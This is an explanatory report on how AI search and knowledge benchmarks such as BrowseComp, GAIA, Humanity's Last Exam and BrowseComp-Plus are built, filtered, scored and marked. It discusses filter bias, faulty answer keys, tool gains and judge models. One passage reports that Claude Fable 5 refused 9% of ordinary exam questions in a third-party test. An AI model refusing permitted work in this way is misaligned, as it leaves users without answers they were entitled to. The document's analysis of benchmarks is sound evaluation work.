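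The results also suggest that access to search is not enough. Products that searched repeatedly and adjusted their queries did best. ByteDance's Doubao scored 26.0% in its deep-search mode and Perplexity scored 22.6%, both behind Deep Research. Products that searched only once scored between 4.8% and 12.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% when it answered from memory but only 7.6% in DeepSeek's search product. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode the model's correct knowledge, but the two scores come from different set-ups, so other differences may have contributed.

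Difficult questions in other languages were still hard for AI systems in late 2026. Aji and colleagues published 423 questions in 13 languages in October, many of which depend on videos, scanned documents or maps. The best system they tested, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash with its built-in search, scored 31.7%. On a sample of 30 questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, native speakers solved 15 and Gemini solved 13, but only 8 were solved by both, so people and models evidently don't always find the same searches hard.

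### Questions that start from images

*BrowseComp-V³* (2026) extends the approach to pictures. Its 300 questions come with 383 images, and the clues are spread across text and pictures on different web pages. The simplest questions concern one part of an image, harder ones require connecting several parts, and the hardest require comparing several images. Agents can search for text, crop an image, or search the web for similar images. All the evidence must be available through public search engines.

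People with PhD-level expertise solved 68% of the questions, with up to 30 minutes for each. That is more than twice the share people solved on BrowseComp, with a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a strong model in early 2026, scored 36% in OmniSeeker, the project's own harness, and 39% in its reasoning mode on OpenAI's website. Both scores are lower than Deep Research's on BrowseComp a year earlier. No model scored above 12% without tools. The questions seem to be hard for models largely because of the images, since people found the answers fairly quickly.

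The benchmark also records how many intermediate goals a system reaches, such as identifying a building in a photo before looking up its architect. GPT-5.2 in OmniSeeker reached 58% of these goals on average, compared with 83% for people. Many of its failed attempts therefore made some progress, which a score based only on final answers would not show.

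## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions chosen because models failed them

BrowseComp's writers checked that a few models failed each question. HLE's organisers made the same check a requirement, so a question went forward only after a panel of leading models had tried and failed to answer it. HLE is therefore a collection of questions that the best models of late 2024 could not answer, which affects how to interpret its scores, especially the early ones.

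### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI invited specialists to submit questions by 1 November. In the invitation, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety asked for questions that would "genuinely impress" the writer if an AI could solve them. It strongly encouraged writers to be at least PhD students or to have five years of experience in a technical job, because undergraduates' questions had proved too easy for the models. As a rule of thumb, a question was probably too easy if a randomly selected undergraduate could understand it.

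The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, from a prize pool of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*, sets out the rules for submitting questions. Each question had to be original and precise, with a short answer that other experts would accept and that a quick web search would not find. It could draw on unpublished research. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction. Contributors also had to supply a detailed solution, their name and their institution.

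| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | over 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated the models | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | about 6,000 |
| Public questions at first release, January 2025 | 3,000 |
| Public questions after corrections | 2,500 |

The 70,000 figure counts attempts, and contributors could change a question and try it again, so there were probably fewer different questions. The organisers kept some accepted questions for a private set. After the release, they paid people to report serious errors, removed questions that were faulty or easy to find by searching, and collected a second private set from late contributors.

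### What the reviewers checked

Every question the models failed went to human reviewers with a graduate degree in the field. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, explains that the organisers added this step because such a question may exploit some weakness in the models without testing advanced knowledge.

In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the best reviewers from the first round chose which questions to include. Their scoring guide had a category for easy questions that models got wrong. It covered questions that were hard only because the models being tested had no calculator and couldn't run code.

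The reviewers mainly judged whether a question was worth asking. They spent an estimated three to five minutes on each one and did not have to verify answers that would take more than five minutes to check. As a result, the dataset included some wrong answers, and experts in a later audit disputed about 15% of the answer key.

### What the questions cover

Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and computer science and AI 10%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed group of other subjects make up 9% each, chemistry 7%, and engineering 4%. Contributors named their own subjects, which include chess, musicology and classical ballet. About 14% of the questions require an image, and 24% are multiple-choice, with at least five options each.

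The large share of mathematics matters because models can be much better at some subjects than others. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 18.6% on mathematics but only 5.2% on the humanities. Its overall score on the questions without images was 13.4%, but it would have been 10.0% if all eight subject groups had counted equally. Mathematics makes up an even larger share when developers leave out the questions with images, accounting for 976 of the remaining 2,158 (45%) according to *ReThinker* (2026).

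### Long reasoning and rare knowledge

HLE mixes questions that are hard to work out with questions that are easy for anyone who knows the subject, as three of the examples in the *Nature* paper show.

One question is about a random process on a network of points. Two markers sit on neighbouring points. At each step, one marker is picked at random and moves to a random point next to the other marker. The question lists five families of networks and asks for which of them every possible placement of the markers becomes equally likely in the long run, wherever they started. It defines the process completely, so the difficulty lies in the reasoning, and someone who knows the standard theory of random processes needs no further facts.

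Another question asks for a translation of a few words from a Roman-era tombstone, transcribed from the script of the ancient Syrian city of Palmyra. A specialist in Palmyrene could probably answer in a minute or two, while someone who has never studied it could think for a week without finding the answer.

A question about Biblical Hebrew quotes a verse from Psalm 104 and asks for every syllable that ends in a consonant sound, following recent research on how medieval scholars in Tiberias pronounced the text. The model has to both know which letters the scholars pronounced and apply this to the whole verse without a mistake.

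Early results suggest that these are separate abilities. The larger o1 scored 7.4% on the mathematics questions without images, far behind o3-mini, but it was ahead on the humanities questions, with 8.8%. Both models reason at length before answering, but a smaller model usually stores fewer facts, which would lower its score most on questions like the one about the tombstone. The humanities evidence is weak because the gap is about seven answers on about 200 questions, compared with more than 100 answers in mathematics.

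### How the filter worked

Four models tried every question: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, tried only the questions without images. GPT-4o also compared the responses with the contributor's answer.

A question with an exact answer was eligible only if all of the models got it wrong. Such answers are hard to guess, so a single correct response was good evidence that current models could already solve the problem.

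The organisers accepted a multiple-choice question even if one model answered it correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. If six models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). Requiring all six to fail would have eliminated about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions even if every model were only guessing. Allowing one model to be right would let about 66% pass (0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵).

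The filter models were bound to score near zero on the remaining questions, however much they knew, because the organisers had removed most of the questions they had answered correctly. Three of them did worse than chance, although they obviously knew more than a random guesser. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. A program that picked options at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would score up to 4.8%, because 24% of the questions are multiple-choice and it would get at most a fifth of those right.

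### Why the filter models did not score exactly zero

Models still get some of the screened questions right, mainly because their answers vary between runs. A model that gets a question right a third of the time will fail a single screening run two times out of three. If the question is accepted, the model still has a one-in-three chance of getting it right in the final test. The multiple-choice rule also let in some questions that one of the models had answered correctly.

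Phan and colleagues reproduce the reviewers' instructions, which point to two more reasons. The automatic marking sometimes missed a correct answer, so reviewers had to check that the models had really failed. Reviewers also edited questions after the screening, and according to the instructions, models often succeed once the formulas are formatted more cleanly.

The models also changed. The final test used the version of GPT-4o from 20 November 2024, so an earlier version must have screened the questions that arrived by the 1 November deadline.

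The organisers kept questions that any model answered correctly in the final test, although they could have removed them. They caution that small differences between scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. Summer Yue, Scale AI's director of research, likewise said in the company's announcement of the results that scores under 10% could be due to randomness.

### The scores published in *Nature*

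The *Nature* paper lists eight models, all tested without tools. The margins of error run from 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

| Model | Used to screen the questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without images) | No | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
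| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

The last three models came out after the questions were public, so their developers could have seen them.

These scores are out of date. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on another reasoning benchmark, reports that the best score on the public leaderboard was about 38% by February 2026. In the preprint on Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues had called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but they dropped this forecast from the *Nature* version.

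### Why early gains overstate progress

Scores rose about ninefold in under a year, from 2.7% to 25.3%, but part of any such rise comes from the filter. Suppose model A correctly answers 400 questions from a pool of 1,000. The organisers remove those and build a benchmark from the other 600. Model B also answers 400 of the original questions correctly, but only 300 of them are ones A answered. Model C answers 500, including 350 that A answered.

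| | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 600 that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, used as the filter | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 40% | 17% |
| Model C | 50% | 25% |

Model B is no better than Model A but appears far ahead of it on the benchmark. Model C is ten points better than A, but their gap on the benchmark is 25 points. The comparison between B and C is much fairer because neither was used to filter the questions. They are ten points apart in the full pool and eight points apart on the benchmark.

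*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports on legal multiple-choice questions that were filtered to keep only those a model could not answer from the options alone, with the question hidden. After filtering, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20% on this blind test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 52% on the same questions. GPT-5.6 is also the stronger model, so the gap reflects both the filter and a difference in ability.

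The effect on HLE was probably smaller, because if up to six models from three companies got a question wrong, a seventh probably will too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering language tests against one model generally lowered all models' scores, and that stronger filter models produced harder tests. HLE's results fit this. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, barely more than o1's 7.8%. Claude 4 Sonnet, also not used in the filter, did no better than o1. Being left out of the filter was evidently not enough to raise a model's score to 20%, so most of the later rise is probably real progress. The first few points above zero are much harder to interpret.

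### Filtering also selects faulty questions

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer fails the question. Selecting questions that models fail therefore lets through nearly every question with a wrong key, along with many ambiguous ones. On HLE, 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed this filter. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

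The 2021 study of filtered language tests similarly found that filtering tended to favour examples on which human annotators disagreed. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. HLE's two review rounds were meant to catch faults that the filter could not, but reviewers who spend five minutes on a question will notice poor wording more easily than a wrong answer to a research-level problem.

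### What a high score would mean

According to the *Nature* paper, high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate both expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers and knowledge at the frontier of science. It would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own or that it is an artificial general intelligence, because HLE consists of structured problems and does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving.

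Kevin Zhou, a physicist at UC Berkeley, drew the same distinction in a comment to *The New York Times*, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. He saw "a big gulf" between taking an exam and working as a physicist. Exam takers know that someone has already found the answer to each question, while a researcher often has to choose the question and may not know whether it can be answered.

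Describing a model's HLE score as "expert-level" also requires care because HLE, unlike GAIA and BrowseComp, has no human score for comparison. A model that scored 40% would know far more across all the subjects than any one person, but it could still do worse than the relevant expert in each subject.

The organisers have toned down how they present the test. The preprint describes HLE as designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The *Nature* version drops "final", removes the full name from the title, and explains the abbreviation once before using it alone.

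### The objection that the questions are obscure

Some critics think HLE rewards the wrong kind of knowledge. According to The Decoder, the AI engineer Niels Rogge argued that memorizing obscure facts is less valuable than practical ability. An opinion article on Science 2.0 calls the questions on Biblical Hebrew pronunciation and ancient languages "just obscure challenges".

The way the organisers chose questions gives this objection some force. People often write about widely used facts, so a model is likely to have learned them in training, and the filter then removes questions about them. The remaining questions tend to test knowledge that few people need. The reviewers' instructions also explicitly allowed difficult trivia, including a handful of questions about films and television.

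Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who contributed questions, defends the focus on specialist knowledge. He says in Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* that intelligence is also about "depth, context and specialized expertise". The organisers say they emphasized mathematics because it tests reasoning that is useful in many fields. The objection is much weaker for questions like the one about markers on a network, where there is little to memorize.

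Even the obscure questions can serve as a sample of broader skills. Hardly anyone needs to know what one tombstone says, but a model that can translate it can probably read other Palmyrene inscriptions. But the filter makes the sample unrepresentative. A historian or chemist mostly relies on knowledge that models already had in 2024, and HLE leaves almost all of that out. A model could therefore improve a lot on HLE without becoming much more useful to either.

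Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to academic tests more generally. He argued that they are easy to create and mark, but that testing how well an AI could do an intern's work would be more informative. The organisers don't really disagree, since they say they want HLE to speed up the move to benchmarks of open-ended work.

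## What tools each test allows, and why the browsing rules differ

BrowseComp lets an agent search the web because it measures how well the agent searches. GAIA leaves the choice of tools to the developer. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tested models without tools, because a model with search could look up answers instead of relying on what it learned in training. In practice, the tests separate search from knowledge less clearly, since developers also run HLE with search and recent models can often answer BrowseComp questions without it.

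### Why the rules differ

BrowseComp is meant to be run with live web access, because without it the test would measure only whether a model had memorized obscure facts. Developers choose the search engine and browsing software. The main restriction is that they usually block pages known to contain the test's answers.

Mialon and colleagues prescribe no tools for GAIA because an assistant can solve most of its questions in several ways, and a user who wants to know how many people enrolled in a trial doesn't care how the assistant found out. They acknowledge that GAIA therefore doesn't measure how well a system uses each tool. They also expected the set-up to have limited influence on scores because a system gets only the question and any attached file, with no worked examples. This was optimistic, given how much the choice of harness later changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

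Search would change what HLE measures. Answering the question about the hummingbird's tail bone from memory takes very detailed knowledge of bird anatomy, but a model with a search engine might only need to find the right dissection paper and copy a number from it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* therefore required "non-searchable" questions. The rule matters less for the question about markers moving on a network, because a model with a textbook would still have to do most of the reasoning itself.

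The organisers can't enforce a closed-book rule, however. Anyone can give the public questions to a model with a browser.

### How HLE's organisers looked for searchable questions

After releasing HLE, the organisers looked for questions that were too easy to answer with a web search. They tested search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with Perplexity's Sonar models, and flagged a question if a model answered it correctly with search but incorrectly without. People then checked each flagged question and removed it if its answer was easy to find online.

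The manual check was needed because models can also get a question right by luck. A model that guesses among five options has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of being right in the run with search and wrong in the run without, even if searching doesn't help. About 96 out of 600 such questions would therefore be flagged by luck alone.

The organisers report that leading models scored about the same before and after the audit. Scores could stay this close even if the audit removed more than a few questions. For example, a model that answers 260 of 2,600 questions correctly scores 10%, and removing 100 questions that it got wrong would raise its score only to 10.4%.

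The search models of the time also limited the audit. GPT-4o with browsing was not good at finding obscure facts, as its BrowseComp score showed. Agents that search dozens of times can probably find some answers that the audit missed.

### HLE scores with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes running HLE in two ways, with reasoning alone and with tools for searching the web, opening pages and running code. With tools, the model can use up to three million tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and it summarizes its earlier work every 50,000 tokens so that it can continue. Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% with tools. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, gives scores for both set-ups.

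Some evaluators keep to the closed-book rule. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis tests models without tools on HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions.

The table compares scores for the same model with and without tools. The last column shows the gain divided by the share of questions the model missed without tools.

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of missed questions |
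|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | HLE | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Seed 2.0 | HLE | 50.2% | 58.2% | 8.0 | 16% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | BrowseComp | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | BrowseComp | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 | 62% |

The last three rows come from *LiveBrowseComp*, which reports pass@4, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's scores.

Tools helped much more on BrowseComp than on HLE. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points on BrowseComp but only 5.8 on HLE, and Kimi K2.6 gained 9.0 on HLE. Models evidently still miss most of the HLE questions that they miss without tools.

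Mythos Preview's gain of 7.9 points equals about 198 questions, and code execution is one of several possible reasons for it. Some of HLE's many mathematics questions are hard mainly because they require long calculations. A model that runs a program to work out an answer hasn't looked anything up, so any gain from code execution doesn't show that the questions are searchable.

Another reason is that a model can look up background knowledge. For the tombstone question, it could find a Palmyrene dictionary and work out the translation. A researcher might approach an unfamiliar inscription the same way, but doing so doesn't demonstrate the knowledge that HLE was meant to test.

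The model might also find the answer on a page that discusses HLE. Anthropic blocks known pages of this kind and marks an answer wrong if a review finds that the model used one. Opus 4.6's score fell from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved review found three more cases. The review looks for sources that directly discuss HLE, so it could miss an answer copied to a page that doesn't mention the test.

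The run with tools also gives the model a larger budget, so some of the gain may come from thinking for longer. Comparing Anthropic's two set-ups can't separate these effects, because the run with tools adds search, code and the larger budget together. A run with code but no search would show how much calculation contributes.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable if their set-ups differ. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces OpenAI's launch figures, in which GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% on HLE with tools, almost the same as Mythos Preview's score without them.

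The same figures give Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 63.8% with tools. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 53% in a test by Artificial Analysis. The 10.8-point gap may overstate the benefit of tools, because the model refused to answer 9% of the questions in that test. If the refusals counted as wrong, it correctly answered 58% of the questions it attempted (53/91), which is less than six points below its score with tools.

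### BrowseComp without browsing

When *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp without tools, their scores ranged from 20.4% to 44.5%. GPT-4o had scored 0.6% a year earlier.

Some of the increase comes from having four attempts. The instructions also told models to make their best guess when uncertain. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would get about 45% of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.86⁴). A model that gave the same answers every time would need to score 45% on a single attempt to reach the same result. MiniMax M2.5's single-attempt score must therefore be between 14% and 44.5%.

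Even a score of 14% is too high to come from blind guessing, because BrowseComp answers are names, titles and numbers rather than multiple-choice options. The models must know something relevant, but a closed-book score can't show whether they saw leaked answers or learned the facts behind the clues.

Not every model does well from memory. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a closed-book score of zero on BrowseComp-Plus for the model it tested. How much memory helps therefore depends heavily on the model, so it is hard to compare models' search skill from BrowseComp scores alone.

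Asking about new facts can reduce this advantage. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on something published in the previous 90 days, and it excludes widely reported events. No model scored above 2% on these questions without tools. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on BrowseComp but 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, and GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%. DeepSeek v3.2 fell only from 51.4% to 37.6%, which put it ahead of GLM 5.1. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones.

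*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models' BrowseComp scores depended partly on what they already knew. This is plausible, but recent pages about minor events may also be harder to find in a search index. All the models used the same commercial search service, so its coverage could have affected their scores.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with EvoBrowseComp, where every answer depends on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without. Some of the clues used older facts, which may be why the score without tools was higher than those on *LiveBrowseComp*. However, AI agents wrote the questions, and when people checked a sample of 400, they found a fault in the question or its evidence about 12% of the time, so some of the wrong answers may be due to the questions.

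### The live web as a test environment

The web changes between runs of BrowseComp. A page with a crucial clue may disappear, making a question harder, or a newspaper may put its archive online, making it easier. A search engine can also change how it ranks pages. If an agent scores five points higher six months later, the increase may come from a better agent or from better search results.

GAIA has the same problem, although its writers chose sources that were likely to last. Mialon and colleagues also had trouble with the tools, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4's official search tool for getting around paywalls, then brought it back. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, so even saving every web page would not make a test of a commercial model fully repeatable.

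Chen and colleagues tried to save the evidence for BrowseComp questions, starting with 1,142 questions for which OpenAI's o3 had listed supporting pages. For 137 of them, at least one page couldn't be downloaded. o3 had invented some of the addresses, and the researchers' software had trouble reading other pages. An agent on the live web can run into the same problems.

They also point out that commercial search services are expensive and don't reveal how they rank pages. According to *CAFE* (2026), live search is realistic but limits how well researchers can control and repeat an experiment.

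### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Its 830 questions all come from BrowseComp.

Chen and colleagues first had to find the evidence, because OpenAI had published only questions and answers. They gave both to o3 and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. They dropped 124 of the 1,266 questions because o3 failed to provide evidence, and another 137 because of download problems, leaving 1,005.

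Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. They marked the passage that supported each clue and decided whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each.

The collection also needed documents that looked relevant but didn't help. Chen and colleagues searched Google for each sub-question that GPT-4o had made from the original questions, and saved up to 100 results per search. After removing duplicates, they had an average of 76 distractors per question.

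### Changing the search engine under the same model

Because the documents were fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the retriever, the software that picks documents for a query, while keeping the model the same. They compared two main types. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that converts texts into lists of numbers and finds documents whose numbers are close to the query's, so it can match passages that use different words from the query.

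Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table shows accuracy and the average number of searches per question.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Searches with BM25 | Searches with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
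| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The better retriever raised every model's score by at least nine points and slightly reduced the number of searches. It also changed the ranking, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from third of these six models with BM25 to last with Qwen3. On the live web, a ten-point gap between two companies' agents could therefore come entirely from their search engines.

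The agent's choice of queries also matters. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single query, the first 100 documents from BM25 contained only 4.7% of the evidence. GPT-5 with the same retriever saw at most about 116 results over its 23 searches, but found 61.7% of the evidence by breaking up the question and changing its queries as it learned more.

To see how much of the difficulty lay in finding documents, Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence and no distractors. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, scored 83.3% in this test, compared with 10.4% when it searched with the better retriever.

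### Removing the evidence

A fixed collection also allows experiments that would be impossible on the live web. In *LiveBrowseComp*, researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer and let six models search what was left. On average, the models got 6.2% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

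*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. The result does show that searching can make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. This could also happen on HLE, where Mythos Preview got a net 198 more questions right with tools but may have missed some that it got right without them.

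But the two conditions also had different instructions. Models were told to commit to their best guess in the closed-book prompt, and to cross-check sources and note uncertainty in the usual search prompt. The remaining documents also included distractors that seemed relevant to the question. A careful researcher might also abandon a correct hunch after dozens of searches failed to support it, so the drop doesn't necessarily show poor judgment.

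### What is lost when the web is frozen

BrowseComp-Plus leaves out 436 of the original questions, about a third. Many are missing because neither o3 nor the annotators could gather all the evidence, even though they knew the answers. The remaining questions may therefore be easier to research than the full set.

The agent also does less browsing. In the standard set-up, it sees only the start of each document and can't follow links, use a website's own search box or consult a map. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

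The collection is also tiny compared with the web, and nearly everything in it was gathered because it related to one of the questions. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues added general web pages, bringing the collection to 9.8 million documents. That is nearly 98 times the original size, though they describe it as roughly ten times larger. They conclude that the larger collection didn't change how the retrievers and agents compared.

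The evidence for this is limited because the experiment covered only two weak agents. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy with the better retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while accuracy with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. The better retriever's lead therefore shrank from about seven points to less than two. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a strong agent such as GPT-5.

According to *CORE* (2026), Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues matched BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a set of web documents that others had assembled for a different purpose. They kept a question only if the collection contained support for every step needed to answer it. The version of ClimbMix used in *CORE* has 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus. The larger collection makes the search more realistic while keeping the documents fixed, but only a small share of the questions meet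 the requirement.

BrowseComp-Plus fixes the set of documents but not how agents search them. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for example, describes agents that search the files with terminal commands instead of a search index. BrowseComp-Plus scores can therefore be used to compare models only if the agents had the same tools for finding and reading documents.

Freezing the web also doesn't stop models from learning the answers. Wang and colleagues criticize BrowseComp-Plus because its questions and documents stay the same while newer models train on more of the web. Fresh questions reduce the problem, but they have to be replaced regularly, and scores on different sets are harder to compare.

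## How answers are marked, from string matching to a model as judge

"Exact match" means different things in different tests. GAIA uses a short program that tidies the model's answer and the key, then checks whether they are the same. HLE calls 76% of its questions "exact-match" because the model must give its own answer instead of choosing from a list, but a second language model decides whether that answer agrees with the key. BrowseComp also uses a judge model. These procedures can therefore mark the same response differently.

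### GAIA's marking program

GAIA's prompt requires the system to finish with a number, as few words as possible, or a list separated by commas. Numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question requires them. Mialon and colleagues report that models at GPT-4's level follow this format easily.

Hugging Face publishes the program that compares the final answer with the key. What the program does depends on the key:

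1. If the key is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the response and converts the rest to a number. The two numbers must be equal. If the conversion fails, for example because the response is "90 participants", the response is wrong.
2. If the key contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits the key and the response at every comma and semicolon, and marks the response wrong if the two lists differ in length. Otherwise it compares the items in order, and all of them must match.
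3. Any other key counts as text. The program removes spaces and punctuation from both answers, changes capitals to lower case and checks whether the results are identical.

The table works through one response of each kind. GPT-4 gave the first, and the other two are invented.

| Key | Response | After tidying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89706.00 | $89706.00 | 89706 and 89706 | Right |
| Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | "saintpetersburg" and "stpetersburg" | Wrong |
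| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | Two items and three items | Wrong |

The first key is a restaurant chain's food sales, which GPT-4 added up from a spreadsheet. GPT-4 included a dollar sign despite the instructions, but the program removes it. The second response names the right city but fails because the program doesn't match "St." with "Saint". This is partly the system's fault, since it didn't follow the instruction in GAIA's prompt not to abbreviate cities. In the third, the program splits the astronaut's minutes into two items at the comma. It would have accepted "5,876" if the key had been a single number.

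The program allows no margin for rounding, so 4.5 fails if the key is 4.6. It also deletes percent signs without converting the number. If the key gives one half as 0.5, the correct response "50%" fails and the incorrect response "0.5%" passes. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes a similar problem in a benchmark for data-processing agents. An agent returned the growth rates of 178 countries as fractions, such as 0.0441, while the key held percentages, such as 4.41, so an exact comparison rejected all 178.

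Developers don't always use Hugging Face's published program. *Memento* (2025), which presents an agent tested on GAIA, describes an exact-match rule that also removes articles. "Louvre" would match "the Louvre" under that rule but not under Hugging Face's. *MCP-Flow* (2025) used GPT-4o to compare GAIA answers with the key, and people checked the cases where its verdict was uncertain. The reviewers accepted a response that had extra words before and after the correct name, which the published program would reject.

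### How HLE's judge works

HLE needs a more flexible method because the same answer can be written in many forms. A model might write 3/8 as 0.375, (x + 1)² as x² + 2x + 1, or acetylsalicylic acid (aspirin) as 2-acetoxybenzoic acid. GAIA's program would treat the two forms in each pair as different answers.

For the results in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, OpenAI's o3-mini was the judge. It received the question, the full response and the key, and had to do four things:

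1. Extract the final answer from the response, or write "None" if there is no exact final answer.
2. Explain whether the extracted answer differs from the key in any meaningful way.
3. Answer "yes" if the two match or if a numerical answer is within a small margin of error, and "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.
4. Copy the confidence that the model stated, or write 100% if it stated none.

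The instructions also tell the judge not to solve the problem and not to argue for any answer other than the key. This is sensible because o3-mini, the judge, answered only 13.4% of the text-only questions correctly when it took the test. If it relied on its own solutions, it would reject many correct answers. But a judge that follows these instructions will grade by the key even when the key is wrong.

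The *Nature* paper notes that comparing answers can still take several steps of reasoning, which is why the organisers chose a reasoning model as the judge. The judge needs some algebra to see that two formulas are equal, and some chemistry to match two names for a compound. The instructions also don't define a "small margin", so one judge might accept 4.55 for 4.6 while another rejects it.

Other groups use different methods on HLE. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists an "Equality Checker LLM" as the judge for HLE-Diamond. *Memento* instead uses F1, which measures how many words the response and the key share. It combines precision (the share of the response's words that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that are in the response):

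F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the key is "Saint Petersburg", the response "Saint Petersburg Russia" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.8. The wrong answer "New York City" scores 0.4 against the key "New Jersey" because both contain "New", and the correct answer "0.375" scores 0 against the key "3/8". An average F1 on HLE therefore can't be compared with the percentage of correct answers.

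### How much guessing adds

Marking is simplest for the 24% of HLE questions that are multiple-choice, but a system can get some of these right by luck. A model that can answer a share *k* of them and picks at random among five options on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/5 on average, so a model that can answer 30% would score 44%.

Picking answers at random can add 4.8 points to a model's score on the whole test, but the gain shrinks to 3.4 points for a model that knows 30% of the answers and 1.9 for one that knows 60%. Adding options also reduces the gain, and the organisers encouraged contributors to change the number of options when a model reached the right one by faulty reasoning. Models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on the others, which is consistent with some guessing.

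### BrowseComp's judge

A response to BrowseComp must include an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, which is almost the same format as HLE's. A model then decides whether the answer matches the key. Chen and colleagues follow this procedure in BrowseComp-Plus, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their judge gets nearly the same instructions as HLE's, including not to solve the problem itself and to allow a margin of error in numerical answers.

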